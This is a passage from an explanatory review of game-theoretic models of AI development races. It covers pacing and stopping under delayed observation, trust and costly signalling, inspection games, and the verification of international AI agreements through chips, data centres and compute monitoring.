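At a hazard of 1, k is 2.5 and 1/k is exactly 0.4, so B(L) stays below 0.4 however long the lag. A firm would not gain by racing even if its rival never found out, so firms need no threat of retaliation to keep pacing.

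Faster observation therefore matters only in the middle region. Cutting the lag from 0.3 to 0.15 would make pacing possible at a hazard of 0.7 but not at 0.6, and no reduction in the lag would make it possible at 0.4. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real technology, since the unit of time could be a month or a decade.

Delay has no advantage in this model, unlike in the race with false alarms. The firms eventually see each other's capability without error, so waiting doesn't make the evidence more accurate, and it gives a cheat time to build a larger lead.

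Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator. Their calculation leaves out any danger from models still inside the firm.

### When stopping is final

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* have a simpler choice. Each develops at full speed until it decides to stop for good. Only further development by the leading firm creates risk, so the risk disappears once both have stopped. It is as if disaster lay at an unknown level of technology that only the leading firm could reach. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but it earns less and less if its rival continues developing.

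If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed at the same level as its own. A firm at that point knows that its rival would see it stop and have no reason to go on, so neither firm has to fear being left behind and neither goes further. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. A real rival gives the last active firm at least as much reason to continue, so the technology always gets at least that far.

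In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a market, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. When the firms are tied, developing further raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from market growth and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 at a technology level of about 3.5, which is the upper limit. The lower limit is about 1.9. If market shares did not depend on technology, both limits would be about 1.0.

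Perfect observation limits this race but does not make it safe. The chance of disaster reaches about 44 per cent at the lower limit and 78 per cent at the upper one. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this example, both firms go to the upper limit. Without competition for market share, the chance would be 22 per cent.

### Waiting for the other to stop first

The argument for the upper limit fails if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the risk continues too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the news arrives after a random lag. The firm then learns that its rival has stopped but not when, and until then it cannot tell whether the rival is still active.

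Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Both firms would like to stop together immediately, because a joint stop is worth 10 times current profit and racing forever is worth 1.18 times. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 times current profit if the rival never finds out.

If the rival will stop as soon as it hears the news, stopping first with a mean lag of m is worth

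0.74 + 9.26/(1 + 1.35m).

This exceeds 1.18 if the mean lag is less than 15. With a longer lag, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The lag can be very long because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as the race, so even a small chance that the news arrives before a disaster makes stopping worthwhile. A lower hazard or a more impatient firm would shorten the longest acceptable lag.

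If the mean lag is less than 15, every equilibrium in this example ends with the firms stopping, but each would prefer to stop second. With a mean lag of 1, a firm whose rival has just stopped can expect 6.9, while the first to stop can expect 4.7. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*, a contest in which continuing harms both sides, but each continues because it hopes the other will give in first. Here, the harm is a greater chance of disaster for both.

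Faster news shortens the war because there is less to gain by outlasting the rival. With a mean lag of 0.1, the two payoffs are 9.5 and 8.9. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected amount by which the technology passes the upper limit is at most of the order of the mean lag, though this could be a large multiple of the lag. In this example, their general bound applies only to mean lags below about 0.05. At a mean lag of 0.01, it allows an expected overshoot of up to 0.18, which could mean about a one in six chance of disaster. The actual overshoot may be much smaller.

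### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival will stop if stopping is in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and that neither knows the other's type. *Trust* here means the probability p that a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can then avoid a race in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time without waiting for news, or one can stop first and hope that the other will follow. Each way requires some minimum trust. With the payoffs above and a mean lag of 2, the two minimums are about 9 and 17 per cent, which gives three regions:

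- Below 9 per cent, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop together immediately and another in which they never stop.
- Above 17 per cent, stopping first pays if the rival seems likely enough to hold out, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever.

In the last region, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most r², where r is the odds p/(1 − p) at the 17 per cent boundary divided by the firm's actual odds. At a trust of 50 per cent, the limit is about 4 per cent. But this limit applies only to pairs of rational firms. If half of all firms never stop, three pairs in four include at least one such firm, and those races end in disaster whatever a rational firm does.

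The minimums are low because the example makes a joint stop so valuable. They are not evidence that rivals need little trust in practice.

### Why faster detection can make things worse first

If one firm stops first, a rational rival responds sooner when news travels faster. But if both firms are supposed to stop together, faster news means that a firm loses less by breaking the agreement, since it can keep racing for a while and stop once it hears that its rival has stopped.

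Suppose trust is about 8 per cent. The payoffs at three mean lags are:

| Mean lag | Stop at the agreed time | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The first two payoffs assume that a rational rival stops at the agreed time, and the last two that it races until it learns of a stop.

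With a mean lag of 2.5, a firm does slightly better by keeping the agreement than by waiting for confirmation, so stopping together is an equilibrium. With a mean lag of 1, waiting is better and the agreement fails. Stopping first is still no better than racing forever, so both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With a mean lag of 0.5, stopping first is better than racing forever, so no equilibrium has two rational firms racing forever with certainty. Fudenberg and Koh put the two turning points at mean lags of about 2.3 and 0.56.

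The recovery is gradual. At a lag of 0.5, the probability that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 90 per cent. This upper limit falls to about 39 per cent at a lag of 0.1, and to 30 per cent if news is immediate. Partial improvements in monitoring may therefore make the race more dangerous when rivals have little trust in each other. Faster signals are less likely to have this effect when rivals have more trust. At a trust of 20 per cent, for instance, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together becomes unsustainable.

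### What the results depend on

The two models differ in more than whether a firm can restart:

| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Racing to Ruin* |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | reversible | permanent |
| Source of risk | capability above the safety threshold, even during a pause | further development only |
| What firms learn late | the rival's capability | that the rival has stopped |
| Detection lag | fixed | random |

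The war of attrition depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, if a firm stops and its rival never follows, the value of the firm's future falls from 1.18 to 0.74. If it could restart, it could stop briefly, see whether the rival followed, and resume if not. It would then lose less by stopping, but its stop would also reassure the rival less. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case for future work. In the other model, the ability to speed up again makes the threat against a cheat possible.

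The source of risk determines whether it can be too late to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can remove the danger at any level of technology by stopping together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that have gone too far above the threshold prefer to keep racing, because a pause leaves them exposed until safety catches up. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* considers risk that persists after firms stop, but only for firms that observe each other perfectly.

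Neither model allows a paused firm to become more capable. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power keeps growing while a laboratory waits, so a pause delays the end of development by less than its own length. The value of a pause also depends on safety research progressing during it. If that research achieves nothing and the hazard per unit of time is constant, a pause increases the total risk during development, because the dangerous period lasts longer. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do.

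Both models have two firms. The upper limit under perfect observation extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops can expect the others to see it and follow. Late observation is likely to be a bigger problem with more firms. If one of five firms stopped and the other four learned of it independently, the last would learn of it after 2.1 times the mean lag, on average. If each rival were rational with probability 0.9, there would be only a 66 per cent chance that all four were. The models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Polborn can't be used to study this effect, because their competitors choose only once.

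Finally, both models assume that the firms agree on the hazard. Suppose that in the first example one firm thinks the hazard is 0.8 and the other 0.4. The second firm expects 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races however cautious the first firm is. Evidence that raised its estimate above 0.5 would make pacing possible if the firms could observe each other quickly enough. But if both firms were pacing because they thought the hazard was 0.6, shared evidence that it was 0.4 would lead them to race.

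## Signalling an intention to be careful

Two developers may both prefer mutual care and still race, because each fears that the other is waiting to exploit its care. Jervis calls the underlying problem the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel. When Germany built a strong fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that the fleet could only be meant for attack.

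Fear also narrows what people consider. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

In Jervis's *spiral model*, one side arms out of fear, and the other sees this as a sign of hostility and arms in reply. The first side then takes the reply as proof that it was right to be afraid.

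### How much trust care requires

Suppose some developers are trustworthy and others are exploiters, and nobody can tell which kind a rival is.

| Type | Both careful | Rushing alone | Both rush | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Exploiter | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

An exploiter has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and a trustworthy developer has trust dilemma payoffs. If a trustworthy developer thinks that its rival is trustworthy with probability p, and that a trustworthy rival will be careful, its expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from rushing. Being careful is at least as good as rushing when p is 2/3 or more.

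Defensive effort can push trust below this threshold. Suppose a developer puts p, the probability that its rival is trustworthy, at 0.7 and then sees the rival double its engineering staff. Suppose also that exploiters always do this, and that trustworthy developers do it half the time to avoid being left behind. Then p falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 0.54, so the developer rushes. A trustworthy rival would learn little from this haste if it realised that its own hiring was the cause, but otherwise it would trust the developer less in turn. Jervis blamed such spirals partly on people's failure to understand them.

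It may also matter whether both sides can see the mistake that started the trouble. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) conclude in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict.

### Why a signal must cost an exploiter more

A trustworthy developer would like to prove that it is trustworthy. If it convinces a trustworthy rival, both are careful and it gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. An exploiter that convinces the same rival can rush alone and get 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3.

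A signal can separate trustworthy developers from exploiters only if it costs an exploiter at least 3 and a trustworthy developer no more than 2. A signal that costs everyone the same, such as a large donation to safety research, therefore can't separate them. If it costs less than 3, exploiters will pay for it too, and if it costs more than 2, trustworthy developers won't pay for it.

Being careful for a while can signal an intention to stay careful, because a player who plans to exploit the other gives up more by doing so. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of reassurance on costly signals and found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round version of his model, in which the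 stakes in the first round are a fraction α of those in the second, so each side can test the other before risking more.

Suppose trust is 0.4, which is too low for care in a single round. Being careful in a first round at full stakes lowers a trustworthy developer's expected payoff by 0.8, because it loses 2 if the rival is an exploiter and gains 1 if the rival is trustworthy. It lowers an exploiter's expected payoff by 1.6, because an exploiter loses 2 against another exploiter and 1 against a trustworthy rival. Being believed helps only against a trustworthy rival, so it is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to a trustworthy developer and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to an exploiter. If the first round has α times the stakes of the second, exploiters stop pretending when 1.6α is at least 1.2, and trustworthy developers are willing to be careful when 0.8α is at most 0.8. The first round's stakes must therefore be between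 75 and 100 per cent of the second's.

*Offensive realists*, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that the right stakes exist in practice. If the stakes are low, hostile states can pretend to be benign without risking much, and if they are high, even benign states will not take the risk. Kydd replied in a 2005 book that suitable stakes always exist, however deep the mistrust.

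His reply holds for the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, where being believed is worth the same to both types, but not for those in the table above, where it is worth more to an exploiter. With the table's payoffs, no single trial round separates the types if trust is below 2/7. At a trust of 0.2, for example, trustworthy developers accept stakes of up to 29 per cent, but exploiters pretend to be trustworthy at any stakes below 33 per cent. Kydd's condition fails because the exploiters are more willing to take the risk.

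Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign. As the model predicts, a careful first move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the careful first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

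But reassurance worked much less well than the model predicts. When each player had only a one in three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. For two of those stakes, the model predicts every benign pair will cooperate. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured the theory, so deep mistrust seems to be a greater obstacle than Kydd's argument implies.

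### How rare aggressors can make a race certain

In Kydd's model, trustworthy players can ignore exploiters if there are few enough of them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even a tiny chance of meeting an aggressor can start a race if players differ by degrees in how inclined they are to arm.

In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Suppose each cost is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A player who builds alone gains 2, before subtracting the cost, and a player who stays unarmed while the other builds loses 150. If neither builds, both get 0.

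Players with costs below 2 build regardless of what the other player does, and they make up 2 per cent of the population. A player with a cost of 4 would prefer that neither side built. But a 2 per cent chance of losing 150 is an expected loss of 3, and building would avoid that loss and probably gain the player 2. So this player builds too, as does everyone with a cost below about 5. The chance of facing new weapons is now 5 per cent, so everyone with a cost below about 9 builds too. As players repeat this reasoning, the share that builds rises to 16, 25, 40, 61, 92 and finally 100 per cent. Every pair ends up in an arms race, although 96 per cent of pairs contain no aggressor.

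Baliga and Sjöström prove that the race is certain, however rare aggressors are, if, for every c, the share of players with costs up to c is at least c divided by the loss from being unarmed (here, c/150). The race can be avoided if low costs are rarer. For example, if only (c/100)² of players had costs up to c, there would be an equilibrium in which fewer than one player in 2,000 built weapons.

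The chain also depends on doubt on both sides. Suppose an honest report makes one player's cost public while the other's stays secret. The first player has to fear only the 2 per cent of rivals who always build, so it can hold back if its own cost is at least 5, as it is 95 per cent of the time. The rival can work this out, so it can hold back too unless it is one of the 2 per cent. A developer that opens itself to scrutiny may therefore prevent a race even if its rival reveals nothing, as long as aggressors are rare.

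### What plain talk can do

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send and does not bind the sender. Such messages seem useless in an arms race, because every player has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that players cannot escape the race simply by saying "hawk" if their cost of arming is low and "dove" if it is high, because the most aggressive players would also say "dove".

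Talk can help if only the players in the middle sound tough. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, "fairly tough" players say "hawk", while "very tough" and "normal" players both say "dove". If both players say "hawk", neither builds weapons, because each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive players. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", normal players refrain and very tough ones build.

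Each group has a reason to keep to its message. Very tough players want their rivals unarmed, and saying "dove" makes that most likely. Normal players say "dove" because saying "hawk" would lead them into more races. Fairly tough players most want to avoid a mismatch, so they say "hawk", after which they always know what the other side will do.

In the example, very tough players have costs below about 12, and fairly tough players have costs from 12 to 25. Without talk, both sides always build. With talk, neither builds in 58 per cent of pairs, one builds in 19 per cent and both build in 23 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race can fall almost to zero if aggressors are rare enough, but they may have to be very rare. Even if only one player in 1,000 would always build, at least one side still builds in 12 per cent of pairs.

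Talk may also fail because the players ignore it, and ignoring it is always an equilibrium. When talk works, it leaves normal players open to deception. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler sent a peaceful message by agreeing to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but did not mean to keep his word. Talk does not help if both sides are known to have prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

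### When the doubt is about the technology

Rivals may trust each other's aims but be unsure how much they would gain by rushing. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that don't know exactly how far military technology favours attack, so they can't tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about the true situation.

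The same argument applies to two trustworthy developers if rushing alone is worth 3 when the technology is dangerous and 5 when it is not. Each sees its own estimate of the danger. If developers were careful at some estimates, one of those estimates would be the lowest. A developer with that estimate thinks its rival's is as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees at most an even chance that its rival will be careful. It needs a chance of at least 2/3 to be careful itself, so it rushes. This contradiction means that both developers rush at every estimate, even when each is sure that the technology is dangerous.

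Acharya and Ramsay find that talk often fails to solve this problem. It has no effect when only one side can speak and has a limited set of messages, and it can fail even when both sides speak. Public evidence is more promising. Baliga and Sjöström note that a sufficiently precise public signal can make more than one outcome possible again in games of this kind. Two developers who doubt each other's estimates may therefore gain more from a joint safety test with published results than from exchanging assurances.

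### Why a state may keep its rivals guessing

Disclosure can also reveal weakness. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that can try to build advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The big power's leader may be someone who never attacks, someone who always attacks, or an opportunist who attacks only if they think the small power is probably unarmed.

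Suppose half of leaders never attack, 10 per cent always attack and 40 per cent are opportunists. The small power loses 12 if it is attacked while unarmed, but only 2 if it is armed. If inspectors reveal whether it is armed, an unarmed small power faces a 50 per cent chance of attack and loses 6 on average, while an armed one faces a 10 per cent chance and loses 0.2, so the weapons are worth 5.8. If the arsenal stays secret, building weapons does not change the chance of attack. If that chance is 35 per cent, the weapons are worth only 0.35 × 10, or 3.5.

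If a weapons programme costs 3.5 after adjusting for the chance that it fails, the small power always builds under disclosure. Under secrecy, it is indifferent between building and not building, and builds only some of the time. It cannot always stay unarmed, because the opportunists would then know it had no weapons and would not be deterred. Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who refused to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

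An armed state may also prefer secrecy. In the model, a few small powers would share their weapons with terrorists, and a state that displayed its arsenal might be mistaken for one of them.

Ambiguity is best for every type of big power only when weapons are neither very expensive nor very cheap. If they are very expensive, the small power would not build them even under disclosure, so the big power loses nothing by learning the truth. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it has succeeded. Even when ambiguity is best for the big power, it can harm the small power, since some opportunists will attack by mistake when the small power is armed.

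The argument applies to a technology race only if a leader could exploit a laggard's weakness, for instance by attacking it or forcing it out of the market. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can't do this, and it becomes more careful when it learns that the laggard is far behind.

### Pauses, disclosures and published limits

A published safety limit places no burden on a developer until its technology reaches that limit. Before then, the limit is cheap talk, whether it comes from an AI company or a state. An exploiter could publish the same limit and abandon it once it became a constraint.

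Some disclosures separate trustworthy developers from exploiters better than others. A careful developer loses little by publishing records of past safety tests, but such records may embarrass one that skipped the tests. Advance notice of a release is a stronger signal, because an exploiter depends on surprise. If its rival has time to respond by rushing too, the exploiter's payoff is 2 instead of 5, which cancels the 3 it gained by being believed. A trustworthy developer that intends to be careful loses nothing by giving notice, but its rival needs some way to check that the notice is complete.

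A developer that pauses gives up progress immediately, so a pause can work like the first round in Kydd's model. But the rival must be able to judge how much progress the developer loses. A developer with nothing ready to release loses little by pausing, and an outsider may not be able to tell.

The usual objection is that a developer can easily reverse a pause. In the example with trust of 0.4, suppose an exploiter can secretly resume work halfway through. The pause then reduces its payoff by 0.8α instead of 1.6α, so α would have to be at least 1.5 to deter it from pretending to be trustworthy. Trustworthy developers will not accept an α above 1, so no pause can distinguish them from exploiters unless rivals can observe at least three quarters of it.

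An open reversal does less harm, because the rival sees it and can respond. A developer that can survive being careful alone for a short time can keep pausing for as long as its rival does.

Other people's reactions to a promise can make breaking it more damaging to whoever made it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers two leaders who each say they will cooperate. If firms under strong competition make costly changes because they expect cooperation, the leaders' statements can fully reveal their intentions. A developer's announcement of a slower schedule might gain credibility in the same way if customers and suppliers changed their plans in response and the developer would suffer when those plans failed.

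## Verification and commitment

Two developers that trust each other's intentions may still want a written limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, signing one does not change the payoffs. A developer still gets 5 if it rushes while its rival keeps to the limit, but only 3 if both keep to it. The limit holds only if someone can check compliance and a developer loses something by breaking it.

### The inspection game

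Suppose an inspector decides each month whether to visit a developer, and the developer decides whether to break the limit, without either knowing the other's choice. The developer gains 2 from an unseen violation and loses 8 if the inspector catches it. A visit costs the inspector 1 and always exposes a violation in time to stop it. An unseen violation costs the inspector 10. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff first:

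| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the developer complies, so the visits are a waste and the inspector stops. The developer then starts to break the rules, and the inspector returns.

In equilibrium, both choose at random. If the inspector visits with probability p, the developer's expected payoff from a violation is 2(1 − p) − 8p, which is zero at p = 0.2. If the developer violates with probability v, the inspector loses 10v on average by staying away and 1 by visiting, and these losses are equal at v = 0.1. The inspector visits in 20 per cent of months, the developer violates in 10 per cent, and 8 per cent of months contain an undetected violation.

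A heavier penalty does not reduce violations. If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, a violation is worth 2(1 − p) − 18p, which is zero at p = 0.1, so the inspector visits half as often. The developer still violates in 10 per cent of months, and unseen violations rise to 9 per cent of months. Lowering the cost of a visit to 0.5 does reduce violations, to 5 per cent of months.

The penalty starts to matter if the inspector can first announce a binding visiting rate. If that rate is just above 20 per cent, the developer loses on average by violating, so it complies. The inspector then loses about 0.2 a month, compared with an average of 1 before. With the penalty of 18, a rate just above 10 per cent is enough, and the inspector's loss falls to about 0.1.

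However, the inspector will be tempted to skip visits that never find anything. A fixed budget or a public lottery for the dates would make the announcement easier to believe, as long as the developer cannot predict the next visit. The announced rate also has to rise if visits miss violations. It has to double to 40 per cent if each visit finds only half of them, and if each finds fewer than one in five, even monthly visits will not deter the developer.

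### When inspection gives too much away

More inspection can make cheating unprofitable, but states seldom agree on as much of it as they need. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the risk that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying will also see enough to help its enemy.

In their model, state B may secretly arm and state A may respond with war or an arms race. Each period, B can pay k to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability a. A detects an attempt with probability q, and there are no false alarms. Let S be what the two states together save by having a deal, compared with its collapse, and let G be how much better off B would be newly armed than caught. B complies if

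δ[a + q(1 − a)]S ≥ δaG − k,

where δ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the most that A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that B loses it. B loses it if the attempt succeeds, because A can see the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1 per period, or 10 in total at δ = 0.9. If the deal collapses, the conflict leaves A with 6 and B with 2, so S is 2. A newly armed B would get 8, so G is 6. If a is 0.2 and k is 0.1, the condition becomes 0.36 + 1.44q ≥ 0.98, and A has to detect at least 43 per cent of attempts. If A's satellites and spies can detect that many, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a *closed deal*.

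If A would detect only 20 per cent of attempts to cheat by itself, B has to let inspectors in, which makes the agreement an *open deal*. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is always possible if inspectors learn nothing else of value, however tempting it is to cheat. If detection were certain and immediate, cheating would gain B no more than having no deal, and both sides would lose the deal's savings. Imperfect monitoring can also be enough, because B prefers the deal to its collapse.

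The difficulty begins when inspections also improve A's prospects in a conflict, for instance by showing it where to strike or whom to recruit. Let W be what A would get from a conflict while B is open to inspection. Both states can gain from keeping the deal only if

1 + δW − k + δ[8a + 2(1 − a)] ≤ 10.

Otherwise, no division of the 10 both satisfies A and stops B from expelling the inspectors and arming. With the numbers above, W can be at most about 6.9, compared with 6 when B is closed. Whether a deal is possible depends on how much of B's payoff in a conflict passes to A for each 10 percentage points of extra detection:

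| Payoff that passes from B to A | Detection needed for compliance | Most that B can safely allow | Deal possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 100% | yes |
| 0.2 | 51% | 66% | yes |
| 0.4 | 66% | 43% | no |

The detection needed for compliance rises down the table because inspection weakens B, so B has more to gain by arming.

How severely transparency conflicts with security depends on how closely an agreement requires inspectors to look and what else they can see while they are there. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on making it into weapons. Verifying the production ban requires access to a few large plants that work slowly. Verifying the weapons ban could require access to many military bases, because weapon assembly is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. Inspections also put a secretive government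 at greater risk than one whose press already reports on its economy and armed forces.

Baliga and Sjöström explain Saddam Hussein's secrecy as a way to deter attack, while Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow him. Saddam could have had both motives.

Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They show that the trade-off arose in all three cases, but not that it caused that spending. Governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons can also cite spying as their objection. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks were hard to satisfy because the inspections on offer were too weak to deter cheating.

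### Technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the trade-off to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They focus on whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated.

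| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites can check them | Warships: outside observers can recognise them, but inspectors in the shipyards would see too much |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment: inspectors must look closely but learn little about other forces | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: inspectors must look closely and learn a great deal |

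For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. The same satellites may also serve both shipping companies and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone" of arms control and place AI in it.

They therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable through distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would have reasons to join, such as government contracts at a premium and access to markets closed to non-members. But a state planning to cheat wants its military systems to pass as civilian, so it has a strong incentive to leave off the watermark. The scheme works only if members can detect unmarked systems or make them hard to build.

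If a limit covered all large AI projects, military and civilian, inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. They would instead check how much computation a developer is doing. But inspections could still expose sensitive information, because the same buildings hold commercial secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work.

### What can be checked in AI development

Developers make an AI model by *training* it, which for the largest models takes many specialised chips working together for a long time. Running the finished model for users is called *inference*. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start from the chips, because they are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and supply with power.

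*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale training. On-site inspectors would check that nobody was using chips for such training. If a technical body judged the available checks too weak, owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Monitors outside a data centre could learn something about its activity from its power draw, heat and network traffic.

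The draft also allows limits on how fast chips can exchange data with each other. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering separate requests does, so slow connections would hinder training but still allow much inference. Inspectors could check the connections without reading the models or the customers' data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises the chance of detection while revealing less information.

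*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible, with a timescale of under two years. It cites a nuclear arms treaty as a precedent and says existing fences and cameras should be good enough if both sides can monitor them. Cameras inside data centres are also standard, though foreign inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips. Monitoring is harder when a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other kinds.

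A developer may also have undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification and suggests looking for such sites through suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Power draw may show whether a known site is developing AI or just running it.

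Training spread over many small sites is harder to detect, because each site may look ordinary. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip should remain useful there. Neither helps much against a better training method that needs fewer chips, because a method is not a physical object that inspectors can find. A chip limit that was strict when the parties signed it may therefore become loose without anyone breaking it.

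The two-year timescale describes how soon the monitoring could be feasible, not how quickly inspectors would catch a cheat, which depends on the checks. If inspectors visit a site in 20 per cent of months and find half of the violations when they visit, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding a given violation each month and would take ten months on average. They would have only a 27 per cent chance of catching a three-month training run before it finished.

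Using several kinds of check makes detection more likely. Six independent checks, each with a 10 per cent chance of success per month, would catch the same run 85 per cent of the time. But checks often fail together. An undeclared site escapes the inspectors, the cameras and the perimeter monitors, and if only whistleblowers and supplier records were left, the chance would fall to 47 per cent. These rates are illustrative. How much delay an agreement can tolerate depends on the danger and the payoffs, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

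### Promises that shifting power makes worthless

Some agreements fail even with perfect verification. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows why, using two states that know everything about each other. Both would rather divide what they want than fight over it, but one is getting stronger.

Suppose two states are again dividing something worth 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, and a war would cost each 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.5 this year and 0.8 from next year on. If A promised to split everything equally forever, each would get 5. War now gives each an expected 4, so both would prefer the promise.

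But next year B's prospects in a war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1. A can then demand almost everything, leaving B with 0.1 a year, and B will accept. Even if A gave B the whole prize this year, B would get only 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, by staying at peace. B therefore attacks now. If p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning this year and later, and c is B's cost of war, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

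In the example, the left-hand side is 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.01.

This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides want the promise made but one will later gain by breaking it. B would see the breach as soon as it happened, but by then it would be too weak to respond. The grim rule in a repeated race, by contrast, depends on a developer being able to punish its rival as severely next year as today. A race leader that promises to share the benefits or slow down after winning is in A's position.

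Verification can still help if the agreement limits the shift in power itself. B would stay at peace if inspectors could ensure that A's chance of winning never rose above 56 per cent. A may have reason to accept such a limit, because otherwise B would attack now. Fearon makes this point about states that gave up some of their new sources of strength to reassure a rival. Stafford and Trager's pact works similarly, since the leader keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate.

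An agreement can also fail because its own terms would shift power from one side to the other. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A laggard asked to hand over its chips as part of a safety agreement might have the same fear.

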